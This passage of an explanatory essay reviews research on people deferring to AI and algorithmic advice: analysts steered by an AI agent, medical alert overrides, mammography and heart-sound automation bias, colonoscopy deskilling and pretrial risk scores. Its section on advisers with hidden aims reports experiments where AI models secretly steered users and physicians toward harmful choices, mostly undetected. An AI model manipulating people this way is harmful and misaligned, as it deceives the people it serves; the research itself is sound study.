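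The direct effect on the final recommendation was much weaker. When the agent favoured one recommendation, the share of analysts who made it rose by 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05, so it is unclear whether the agent's opinion on the recommendation had any direct effect. There was also no firm evidence that the agent led people to recommend a policy their own estimate contradicted (23 points, p = 0.110).

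But the estimates depended on the earlier choices. Suppose the benefit is 5% when measured by yield per hectare and 2% when measured by yield per unit of cost. If the threshold is 3–4%, choosing the measure almost decides the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, which is weaker evidence because it was not among the planned tests, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the analysts' recommendations from the four earlier coin flips alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

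The credit officer is in a similar position. She may feel free to approve or refuse the café's loan, and may in fact be free, but an earlier choice about how to measure turnover could leave her with only one reasonable answer.

### What the analysts said afterwards

Fifty-two percent of the analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None suspected that the agent had been assigned its opinions. Analysts who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

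Participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, so poor memory doesn't explain this. Their accounts left out how they had reached those decisions.

People are unreliable at explaining their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and almost all denied that position mattered. The estate agents did something similar when they credited their professional judgement.

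The 15% figure needs care because silence about the agent may reflect the question more than any lack of awareness. An analyst asked to justify a statistical method will naturally give a statistical reason, just as a doctor asked why she prescribed a drug won't usually name the lecturer who taught her about it. The 52% figure is also more plausible than it may seem, because it refers to the recommendation. The agent's direct effect there was uncertain, and many analysts may have reasoned from the estimate to the recommendation by themselves.

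Even so, an organisation will learn very little by asking its approvers whether they made the decision. People who always followed the coin were about as confident as people who sometimes departed from it. Their written reasons look like independent thought because the agent had given them good reasons to repeat. If a bank requires its officers to record a rationale for every loan, they could end up restating the scoring system's arguments in their own words.

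### How far the result carries

The 72-point effect is too large to be due to chance in a small sample, but it comes from one task with synthetic data and an agent instructed to favor one side. The analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. A credit officer with twenty years of lending to cafés might start with stronger views. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that neither research experience, self-rated skill nor trust in AI reliably changed the effect, though 50 people are too few to detect anything but large differences between groups.

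The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration stops researchers from choosing their tests after seeing the results. The coin flips were random regardless of when the plan was registered, and no choice of test could have produced a 72-point gap without a real effect. The late date would matter more for a borderline result like the 17-point effect.

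Following the agent also didn't lower the quality of the analysts' work, since every option was defensible. Working with it may even have helped them. 凤凰网 reports that analyses done without an agent took a median of 90 minutes and 55% had serious flaws in method or code, while those done with the agent took 65 minutes and 6% had such flaws. The group without an agent was small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, so its members may have differed in other ways. The gap in flaws is still wide enough to take seriously. A manager could reasonably accept more influence from the agent in exchange for far fewer mistakes.

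Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while doing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they completed less. Expertise seems to help most where there is a mistake to find. In the coin-flip trial there was usually no mistake, and as Cornelißen points out, a review that looks only for errors will always pass such choices.

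### Does being persuaded count as losing the decision?

A judge who is convinced by a barrister still decides the case. Likewise, if the analysts heard a good argument for yield per hectare and agreed with it, one could say they exercised their judgement as they should. Herdağdelen and colleagues allow for this, and don't claim to know whether people were persuaded or merely went along.

If the coin had landed the other way, the same analysts, as a group, would mostly have chosen the opposite method, and would presumably have found the arguments for it just as good. A judge hears both sides, but the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the alternative, and its users often didn't ask. Their agreement with its argument is therefore weak evidence of how that argument would fare against its rival.

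Two equally defensible methods can serve different interests. Weighting farms by production, for example, gives large farms more influence on the result than weighting them equally. Members of a farming cooperative might care a great deal which method was used, and they would expect a person to have thought about it. For some technical choices, though, nothing seems to be at stake. An arbitrary choice then seems acceptable, and an expert does well to save her attention for harder questions.

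The trial did not test whether the analysts would have resisted a bad argument, because the agent was honest and made a reasonable case each time. Like the loan officer who defers only on close calls, they might still have caught gross errors. But on choices like these, whoever sets the agent's leaning has most of the real authority, even if each analyst sincerely accepted its argument.

Outside the laboratory, an agent can have a leaning even though no coin flip assigned it one. Cornelißen reports that when the researchers ran the agent without assigned opinions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Fifty human analysts would probably have disagreed more, and the board would have seen from their disagreement that the answer depended on the method. If all fifty use the same agent, the board may see a consensus that comes from one model's default choices. Turner adds that an analysis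 can have flawless code and still rest on choices its author barely considered. Before signing an analysis, he wants to be able to say how its conclusion would change under the alternatives.

### Do explanations help?

The evidence has long been disappointing for one obvious remedy, which is to make the system explain itself so that the approver can follow good reasoning and reject bad. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further and made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

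Later work found that explanations can help. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's advice. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. In the checking model, a useful explanation lowers c, the effort of a check. The credit officer can quickly check "Turnover fell 8% in March, page 12" against the cited page, but "The applicant's profile suggests elevated risk" gives her nothing to verify, though she can still copy it into the file.

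This also suggests why explanations could do so little for approvers' independence in the coin-flip trial. A close call has no wrong answer to expose, so an argument for one option only adds weight to it. To give the approver a real comparison, an explanation would have to include the best case for the alternative, which Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest agents should do.

Giving people more reasons doesn't always change what they decide. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. The chatbots shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often than the human advisers did, and people rated them more convincing, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

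Donors may hold firmer views about their own money than analysts do about how to weight farms. Or the advisers may have pushed different people in different directions, which would leave the average unchanged. Taken at face value, the experiment gives a second reason to distrust people's own accounts of how an AI influenced them. Cheung's participants said the AI was convincing but donated no differently on average, while the analysts followed the agent and seldom mentioned it.

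### Advisers with hidden aims

The agent in the coin-flip trial argued honestly for reasonable options. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025; published in *PNAS* in September 2026) tested what happens when an adviser secretly promotes a bad one. The 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or personal problems, such as criticism at work. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns and rated them again.

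A 2025 preprint compared three AI advisers. One was neutral. The second had hidden instructions that awarded it 100 points for moving the user to a particular harmful option and none for the best option. The third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics. People considering purchases switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either steering adviser, compared with roughly a third with the neutral one. The published version puts the effect at up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal problems, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026).

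The manipulation tactics added no reliable effect, so a hidden aim was enough to steer people. Among people considering purchases, 87% and 79% called the two steering advisers helpful, though 13% and 29% mentioned possible ulterior motives without being asked. The scenarios were hypothetical, the advisers knew each user's personality profile, and the participants were not professionals deciding within their own field.

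Physicians did not do much better in their own field. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave 225 physicians anonymised cases from neurocritical care, their shared field, and an AI model to consult. A hostile version of the model steered them towards harmful decisions in some cases, and a helpful version steered them towards correct ones in others. The physicians made the harmful decision at 49% of the targeted points with the hostile version and at 2% with the helpful one, and clinical experience did not clearly protect them. Of the 190 who made at least one harmful decision with the hostile version, 141 reported nothing unusual about that version. Two of the physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

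## Medicine: dismissed alerts and accepted diagnoses

Doctors seem to trust machines too much in one setting and too little in another. They followed a hostile AI model into harmful decisions about half the time, but in daily practice they dismiss most of the warnings from their prescribing software.

The evidence suggests that doctors dismiss drug alerts and accept suggested diagnoses partly because those responses take less effort. A doctor who sees a drug alert has already chosen the drug. She can dismiss the alert with a click, while heeding it means finding another treatment. Accepting a suggested diagnosis also takes only a click, and saves her from working out her own. But doctors also respond to how often they believe the system is right, so a hospital may not be able to change their decisions just by changing which response takes more work.

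### Alerts that are usually wrong

Prescribing software compares each order with the patient's allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function, and interrupts the doctor if it finds a conflict. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these alerts. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of them, depending on the study. In many of the studies, pharmacists or physicians checked a sample of the overrides against patient records and guidelines, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of those overrides appropriate.

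| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

The override rate alone is a poor measure of how well doctors decide. In one intensive-care study in the review, doctors overrode 93% of dose alerts, and 89% of those overrides were appropriate. In a study of outpatients, doctors overrode 78% of alerts about kidney function, but only 29% of those overrides were appropriate.

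Little has changed since. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports an average override rate of 79.8% for drug interaction alerts. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another.

Doctors dismiss so many alerts partly because so few matter. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant, so a doctor who dismissed them all unread would have been right 93% of the time. The number of alerts can also be overwhelming. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* describes two Saudi hospitals where the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 inpatient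 drug orders and doctors overrode 95% of all alerts.

A doctor who dismisses alerts unread, like one who rubber-stamps recommendations, responds in almost the same way whether the system is right or wrong. She keeps real authority over the prescription, but she dismisses the rare good warning along with the rest, so the alerts give the hospital almost no protection. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary-care clinicians who overrode most often. About a third were inappropriate, and 34 of those exposed patients to a higher risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. In the five studies in Poly's review that looked at harm, inappropriate overrides were associated with more adverse drug effects.

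Hospitals learn little from the reasons doctors record for overriding alerts. The most common reason is "will monitor", which O'Sullivan and colleagues found uninformative about why doctors override. At the Saudi hospitals, doctors gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides.

Doctors seem to accept more alerts when the alerts are more relevant, so ease of dismissal is probably not the only reason they dismiss them. The clinics in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had screened out many unimportant warnings, and clinicians there accepted 40% of the remaining 24,849. Doctors also tend to accept more alerts when hospitals grade them by severity, though some hospitals also make severe alerts harder to dismiss, which may account for part of that difference.

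### Following a wrong mammogram reading

The best-known evidence that doctors accept wrong diagnostic suggestions comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and the system suggested a category. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

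| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the danger, which in a clinic could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

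No AI produced the suggestions, so, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they think comes from an AI, not how they work with a real product. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the results don't show how they would have done alone, or whether the advice helped. If the inexperienced group would have been right 70% of the time without it, then on these figures they would do better with the system as long as it was wrong less than about 16% of the time, but it was wrong 30% of the time in the second set.

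A newer British study, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, did measure unaided reading. It tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience, who read 60 cases unaided and, six weeks later, read the same cases with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported in July 2026 that, in the 14 cancer cases the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

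When the AI wrongly marked a healthy breast, though, the readers correctly cleared the case 39% of the time with the AI and only 21% without it. Simple deference would have produced the opposite result. The least-effort explanation fits better, since clearing a case requires nothing further, while recalling a patient means marking an area and justifying it. The result would also fit if the readers wanted stronger evidence before recalling anyone when they had the AI, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, the share of healthy cases cleared.

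The eye-tracking suggests that laziness wasn't the main problem. In the cancer cases the AI missed, the readers' eyes settled on points about 6% less often and for about 4% less time, but the share of cancers they caught fell by almost half. They apparently still looked, but took the lack of a mark as evidence that there was no cancer. However, the study was small, with ten readers and 14 missed cancers, and its averages over the whole image could hide an area the readers neglected.

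Both experiments contained far more wrong advice than a good system would give. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tested a commercial tool on 150 mammograms and found that radiologists were more accurate on average with it than without it.

### Forty heart sounds

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports the clearest test of the least-effort explanation. In the experiment, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The instructions listed the AI's accuracy in earlier validation as 96%.

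In fact the researchers had set the advice themselves. It was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. With the last ten, they also showed a picture of the sound from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had broken down. Half the physicians saw the AI's advice before they answered. The other half used decide-first review, in which they answered, saw the advice and could then change their answer.

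The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block the AI was always wrong and there were two possible answers, so the physicians rejected 58% of its proposals and accepted 42%. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked whether it had changed.

Answering before they saw the advice didn't help the physicians. In the last block, those who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group and wide variation within the groups, the gap may be partly chance, so the study is stronger evidence that answering first didn't help than that it did harm. In the experiment on trainee teachers, by contrast, making an independent judgement first gave some protection.

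Saving effort can't explain why the physicians who answered first later abandoned correct answers. They had already listened and decided, and they had to enter a second answer even if they kept the first. Their unaided answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but their confidence in them fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI.

The physicians were often reasonable to change their answers, given what they had read about the system. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, the AI really is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 22% of the sounds, and the AI will be right in six out of seven disagreements. The physicians' mistake in the last block was to keep relying on the 96% figure. They could have noticed that something was wrong, because an AI that is always wrong would disagree with such a physician on about eight sounds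 in ten instead of two. But nobody told them which answers were correct, so a run of disagreements could equally have meant that they were bad at the task.

A collapse from 90% to zero within 40 cases is more abrupt than most real faults, which may be much subtler. The physicians also had no patient to examine. A real clinic offers more clues, but more distractions too. Schlicker and colleagues found no sign that professional experience changed the result, though their sample contained few senior doctors.

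Doctors dismiss alerts because they have learned that alerts are usually wrong, while the physicians judging heart sounds accepted the AI's diagnoses because they believed it was usually right. Both groups applied a sensible general expectation to an exceptional case, where it failed. Checking would reveal the exception, but it takes effort, so doctors are less likely to do it.

### Radiologists who use the AI too little

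Other experts give an accurate AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at separating patients with a condition from those without it.

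Even so, the AI's predictions didn't improve the radiologists' assessments on average. The radiologists did take them into account, since the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI than without it. Their assessments did improve when they saw the patient's history, which the AI didn't have.

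Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI less weight than its accuracy justified, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence even though it was based on the same X-ray they were reading.

Someone can make both mistakes at once. Suppose a radiologist starts at even odds that a patient has a disease, then sees a shadow that raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI also reports 80%, based only on the same shadow. Its report adds no information, so she should stay at 80%. If she treated it as a second, independent finding, she would multiply the odds again to 16 to 1, or 94%. If she gave it half the weight an independent finding deserves, she would be undervaluing the AI but would still reach 8 to 1, or 89%, which is overconfident.

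Agarwal's radiologists gave the AI too little weight on average, while those in the mammography experiments followed it into particular errors. These findings are compatible, especially if radiologists can't tell which of the AI's predictions are wrong. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with the AI's help.

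Cardiologists have shown a similar reluctance. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026), by Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, an AI identified all 100 cases of a severely narrowed heart valve in a set of 200 ultrasound scans. Five cardiologists reading the scans diagnosed no more cases with its help than without it, although they agreed with one another more, reported faster and were more likely to refer patients for further tests. Some doctors don't use a helpful device at all. Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* describes a trial in which doctors who used an AI stethoscope as intended found more heart disease, but too few doctors used it that way for it to have much effect overall.

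### Where AI support has improved detection

AI has had more success in colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancerous, such as adenomas. The system marks possible growths on the live image, and the doctor decides whether to act. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

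The review *Colorectal Cancer* cites a 2025 analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 participants, in which AI support raised the detection rate by 20% in relative terms and cut the share of missed adenomas by 55%.

Gains in trials often shrink in ordinary practice, but a large American study found a gain there too. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US health system for veterans, which installed AI detection devices at 42 randomly selected facilities. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at those facilities and slipped from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 comparison facilities. The benefit did not depend on how long ago the endoscopists had qualified. Half of those who answered a survey complained of too many false positives, but the endoscopists evidently dismissed enough of the bad prompts and acted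 on enough of the good ones for the system to be worth having.

### Whether endoscopists lose skill

A doctor who relies on the system's marks may become worse at finding growths without them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this decline at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it only on randomly chosen days. The study compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with unassisted ones from the three months after. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

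Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

But other things changed over the same months. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 after it. The later patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. The endoscopists may also have worked faster, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The centres with the highest initial rates also saw the largest falls, which can happen simply because a more ordinary period tends to follow an unusually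 good one.

The detection rate in AI-assisted examinations gives another reason for doubt. It was 25.3%, higher than the unassisted rate in the same months but lower than the unassisted rate before clinics began using the AI. A loss of skill among endoscopists might explain this, but so would busier clinics or different patients, which would have affected examinations both with and without AI. If the AI did make unassisted examinations worse, some trials have overstated its benefit, because they compared it with doctors whose skills it had already weakened.

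It is also unclear whether the endoscopists lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that outside events over time are unlikely to explain the drop, because the skills of such experienced endoscopists would hardly change in a few months. That argument counts equally against AI having eroded their skills. Reduced attention, which the researchers also suggest, seems more plausible, because someone used to AI assistance may search less carefully when it is off.

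Later studies have not reproduced the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among less experienced endoscopists, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. Once the analysis allowed for differences between the endoscopists, 36.3% was not clearly different from the original 31.9%, so there was no sign that using the AI had lastingly improved their skills or weakened them.

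The Norwegian trial can't rule out a loss, however. Its margin of error for experienced endoscopists includes a fall of about five points, close to the Polish figure, and its measure would not detect a decline in the ability to spot the smallest growths.

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) found no decline in unassisted detection over three years at a Japanese centre, and endoscopists who were good at it from the start improved. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), they caution that studies of whether AI erodes skill differ too much to support a firm conclusion. The worry is reasonable in colonoscopy, but nobody has yet established that this loss of skill happens.

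If approvers do get worse at finding errors, they would have less reason to look for them, and this would drive authority drift. For the credit officer, checking was worthwhile when the system was wrong more than about 4.1% of the time. If her checks found 30% of errors instead of 60%, that threshold would rise to about 8.1%. She would then check less often, get less practice and become worse still. The hospital or bank would also be unable to switch the system off once nobody could do the work without it.

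### What separates useful support from rubber-stamping

Doctors get the most from an AI when they have evidence that it lacks or can test what it proposes. An endoscopist can bring the camera closer to a marked spot and send the tissue to a laboratory. Agarwal's radiologists benefited from patient histories that the AI had never seen. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment had only the recording and a picture of it, and for the last ten sounds the two didn't match. By contrast, clinicians in a study of 357 patients at risk of heart disease had a working system and the patient in front of them. HealthDay's *AI-enabled stethoscope detects more valvular heart disease cases* (2026) reports that the AI stethoscope in that study detected 92.3% of valve disease cases, compared with 46.2% for an ordinary one.

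Evidence only helps reviewers who have time to examine it. The radiologists in Agarwal's study spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient. A doctor who receives three alerts per drug order, or an insurer's medical reviewer who signs denials in bulk, can't spend nearly that long on each one. In the British mammography study, cases with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read and cases with none took 25, so extra marks take up time that a reader might have spent on the unmarked parts of the image.

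Experience gives some protection, as the mammography experiment showed, but a hospital shouldn't rely on it. The most experienced radiologists still followed many wrong suggestions, and experience made no clear difference when physicians faced a failing heart-sound AI or a hostile chatbot. Experience probably helps most when doctors have learned how their past cases turned out, but they often don't get that feedback. A doctor who overrides an alert seldom learns whether the patient came to harm, and a radiologist who clears a mammogram may wait years for a missed cancer to appear.

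Even with good feedback, an individual doctor may not be able to tell that a system has deteriorated. If its accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, she would see about four errors in 40 cases instead of one or two, which could easily be bad luck. A hospital with 4,000 cases would see about 400 errors instead of 160, provided someone established the right answers. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can watch for changes across many patients, should share responsibility for noticing that a system has failed.

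## Courts: judges who often depart from risk scores

In much of the United States, judges receive a computed risk score when deciding whether to release someone after an arrest. A 2019 survey cited in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) found that close to two-thirds of jurisdictions used such a tool. Judges are free to disagree with the score and often do. In Harris County, Texas, they departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, according to a federal court finding described in *Judging Risk*.

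In courts, real authority has stayed largely with the judges. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But judges who keep their authority don't necessarily use it well, and an effect that is modest on average can still be large for some defendants.

### How a criminal record becomes a recommendation

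The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial tool, estimates the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime before trial. According to Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the tool uses nine factors, covering age and criminal history but not race or gender, to produce a six-level score for each of the first two risks and a yes-or-no flag for the third. A fixed formula then combines these with local considerations, such as how much misconduct the county will tolerate, and recommends either cash bail or release on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Sentencing scores work in a similar way but predict whether a convicted person will offend again.

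Kentucky used an even simpler tool from 2011 to 2013, a points table that *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces. A defendant with another case pending got 7 points. A prior failure to appear, prior misdemeanour convictions and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2 points each. A defendant with all four scored 13, which counted as moderate risk, and one felony conviction would have added a point and raised the rating to high. The judge heard only "low", "moderate" or "high", so she could not distinguish a score of 13 from a score of 6.

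The points rank defendants, but someone has to choose the cut-off for recommending release. In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature recommended release without money bail for everyone scoring below 14. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that this covered 90% of cases, while judges had been granting such release in only 32%. A cut-off of 4 would have matched existing practice, so by setting it at 14, the legislature was asking judges to change their habits.

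### Kentucky's law and its fading effect

The law also made the risk level a compulsory part of the bail discussion. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using more than a million criminal cases. She looked for a sudden change when the law took effect, since gradual trends in crime or policing would not produce a jump in a single month. Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released rose only slightly. The effect eroded over the following years as judges drifted back towards their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose.

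Stevenson and Doleac's *Roadblock to Reform* (American Constitution Society, 2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. The recommended default was release without money bail, but the median judge granted it to only 37% of these defendants.

A before-and-after comparison captures the effects of everything that changed at once, and this law ran to about 150 pages. It also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright tried to isolate the recommendation's effect by excluding those offences and comparing low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk defendants, from a base of 31%.

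Albright also compared people just either side of the cut-off. After the law, defendants scoring just below 14 were 13.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those scoring just above it. The gap was already 6.1 points before the law, because judges had heard the labels "moderate" and "high", so the recommendation accounts for the other 7.6 points. Allowing for judges who had previously ignored the labels reduces this to 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 were released without money bail, so even 6.2 points is an increase of nearly 40%.

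Judges were already using the risk levels in about 80% of cases, so new information explains little of the change. Albright argues that the recommendation moved some of the blame for a bad release from the judge to the legislature. The data fit both that explanation and a simpler one, that judges took the new law as an instruction from elected lawmakers and made some effort to comply.

### Virginia's sentencing scores

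Virginia used risk scores to identify people convicted of non-violent felonies who could safely avoid prison. According to *Roadblock to Reform*, the share of eligible offenders diverted from prison would have risen by up to 25% if judges had followed the tool's recommendations. Instead, it fell from 34% to 33% when the state adopted the tool. The median judge diverted only about 40% of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

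In their fuller study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac found that total incarceration stayed about the same because shorter sentences for people with low scores offset longer ones for people with high scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Racial disparities did not clearly change statewide, but they grew in the courts that seemed to rely on the scores most.

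One source of disagreement was age. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges kept treating them leniently because they considered young people less to blame. This leniency serves a purpose of sentencing that the score doesn't measure, so evaluating judges only by reoffending would misclassify it as poor prediction.

Another study of Virginia's courts is more favourable to the tool. Tulane University researcher Ho found that following the recommendations reduced incarceration and reoffending and narrowed the gap between sentences for men and women, according to the university's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*. The two studies are compatible if diversion helped those who received it but judges granted it too rarely to change the state's totals. Ho also found that judges were more likely to refuse the recommended alternatives to jail when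 a low-risk offender was Black.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the most direct test of a score's influence. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers arranged for a judge to receive the PSA in some bail hearings and not in others. Court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the assignment was based on those numbers, which made it effectively random. The researchers computed the PSA's recommendation for every case, so they also knew how often the judge's decisions matched recommendations she hadn't seen.

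The judge's decisions matched the risk score's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when she didn't have the score and 75.5% when she did. The 5.6-point difference has a standard error of 2.0, so it is probably not due to chance, and it implies that seeing the score changed at least about one decision in 18. Someone who knew only the 75.5% figure might have thought the score had far more influence.

The counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' analysis also show where her decisions changed.

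| PSA recommendation | Cash bail imposed, score withheld | Cash bail imposed, score provided |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% of 599 cases | 11.4% of 613 cases |
| Cash bail | 43.3% of 344 cases | 51.6% of 335 cases |
| All cases | 25.2% of 943 cases | 25.6% of 948 cases |

Seeing the score made the judge about eight percentage points more likely to impose cash bail when the tool recommended it, and about three points less likely when it didn't. The smaller decrease applied to more cases, so the overall rate of cash bail barely changed. Even when she saw the score, she rejected almost half of the tool's recommendations for cash bail.

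It is harder to establish whether her decisions improved. If she imposes cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way round this. Let r be the share of people who must post cash bail, and m the share who get a signature bond and then misbehave. Let q be the share who would misbehave if everyone got a signature bond, which nobody can observe. The judge has been too lenient with m. Cash bail went to q − m of the people who would have misbehaved, so the remaining r − (q − m) had to post it unnecessarily. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives

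total mistakes = 2m + r − q.

Because cases were randomly assigned to come with or without a score, q should be the same in both groups, so it cancels when one total is subtracted from the other. The score left the judge's error rate essentially unchanged.

If the tool's recommendations had been binding, the error rate would probably have been significantly higher than the judge's for both missed court dates and new violent crime. A large language model put in the judge's place also did worse.

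The PSA may have fared badly because it recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it, in 36% of all cases compared with about 25%. Under the formula, a harsher rule reduces the total number of mistakes only if more than half of the additional people given cash bail would have misbehaved without it. A county might have got a better result by using the same scores with a more lenient cut-off, or by counting a wrongful release as a graver mistake than unnecessary bail, since this measure gives them equal weight.

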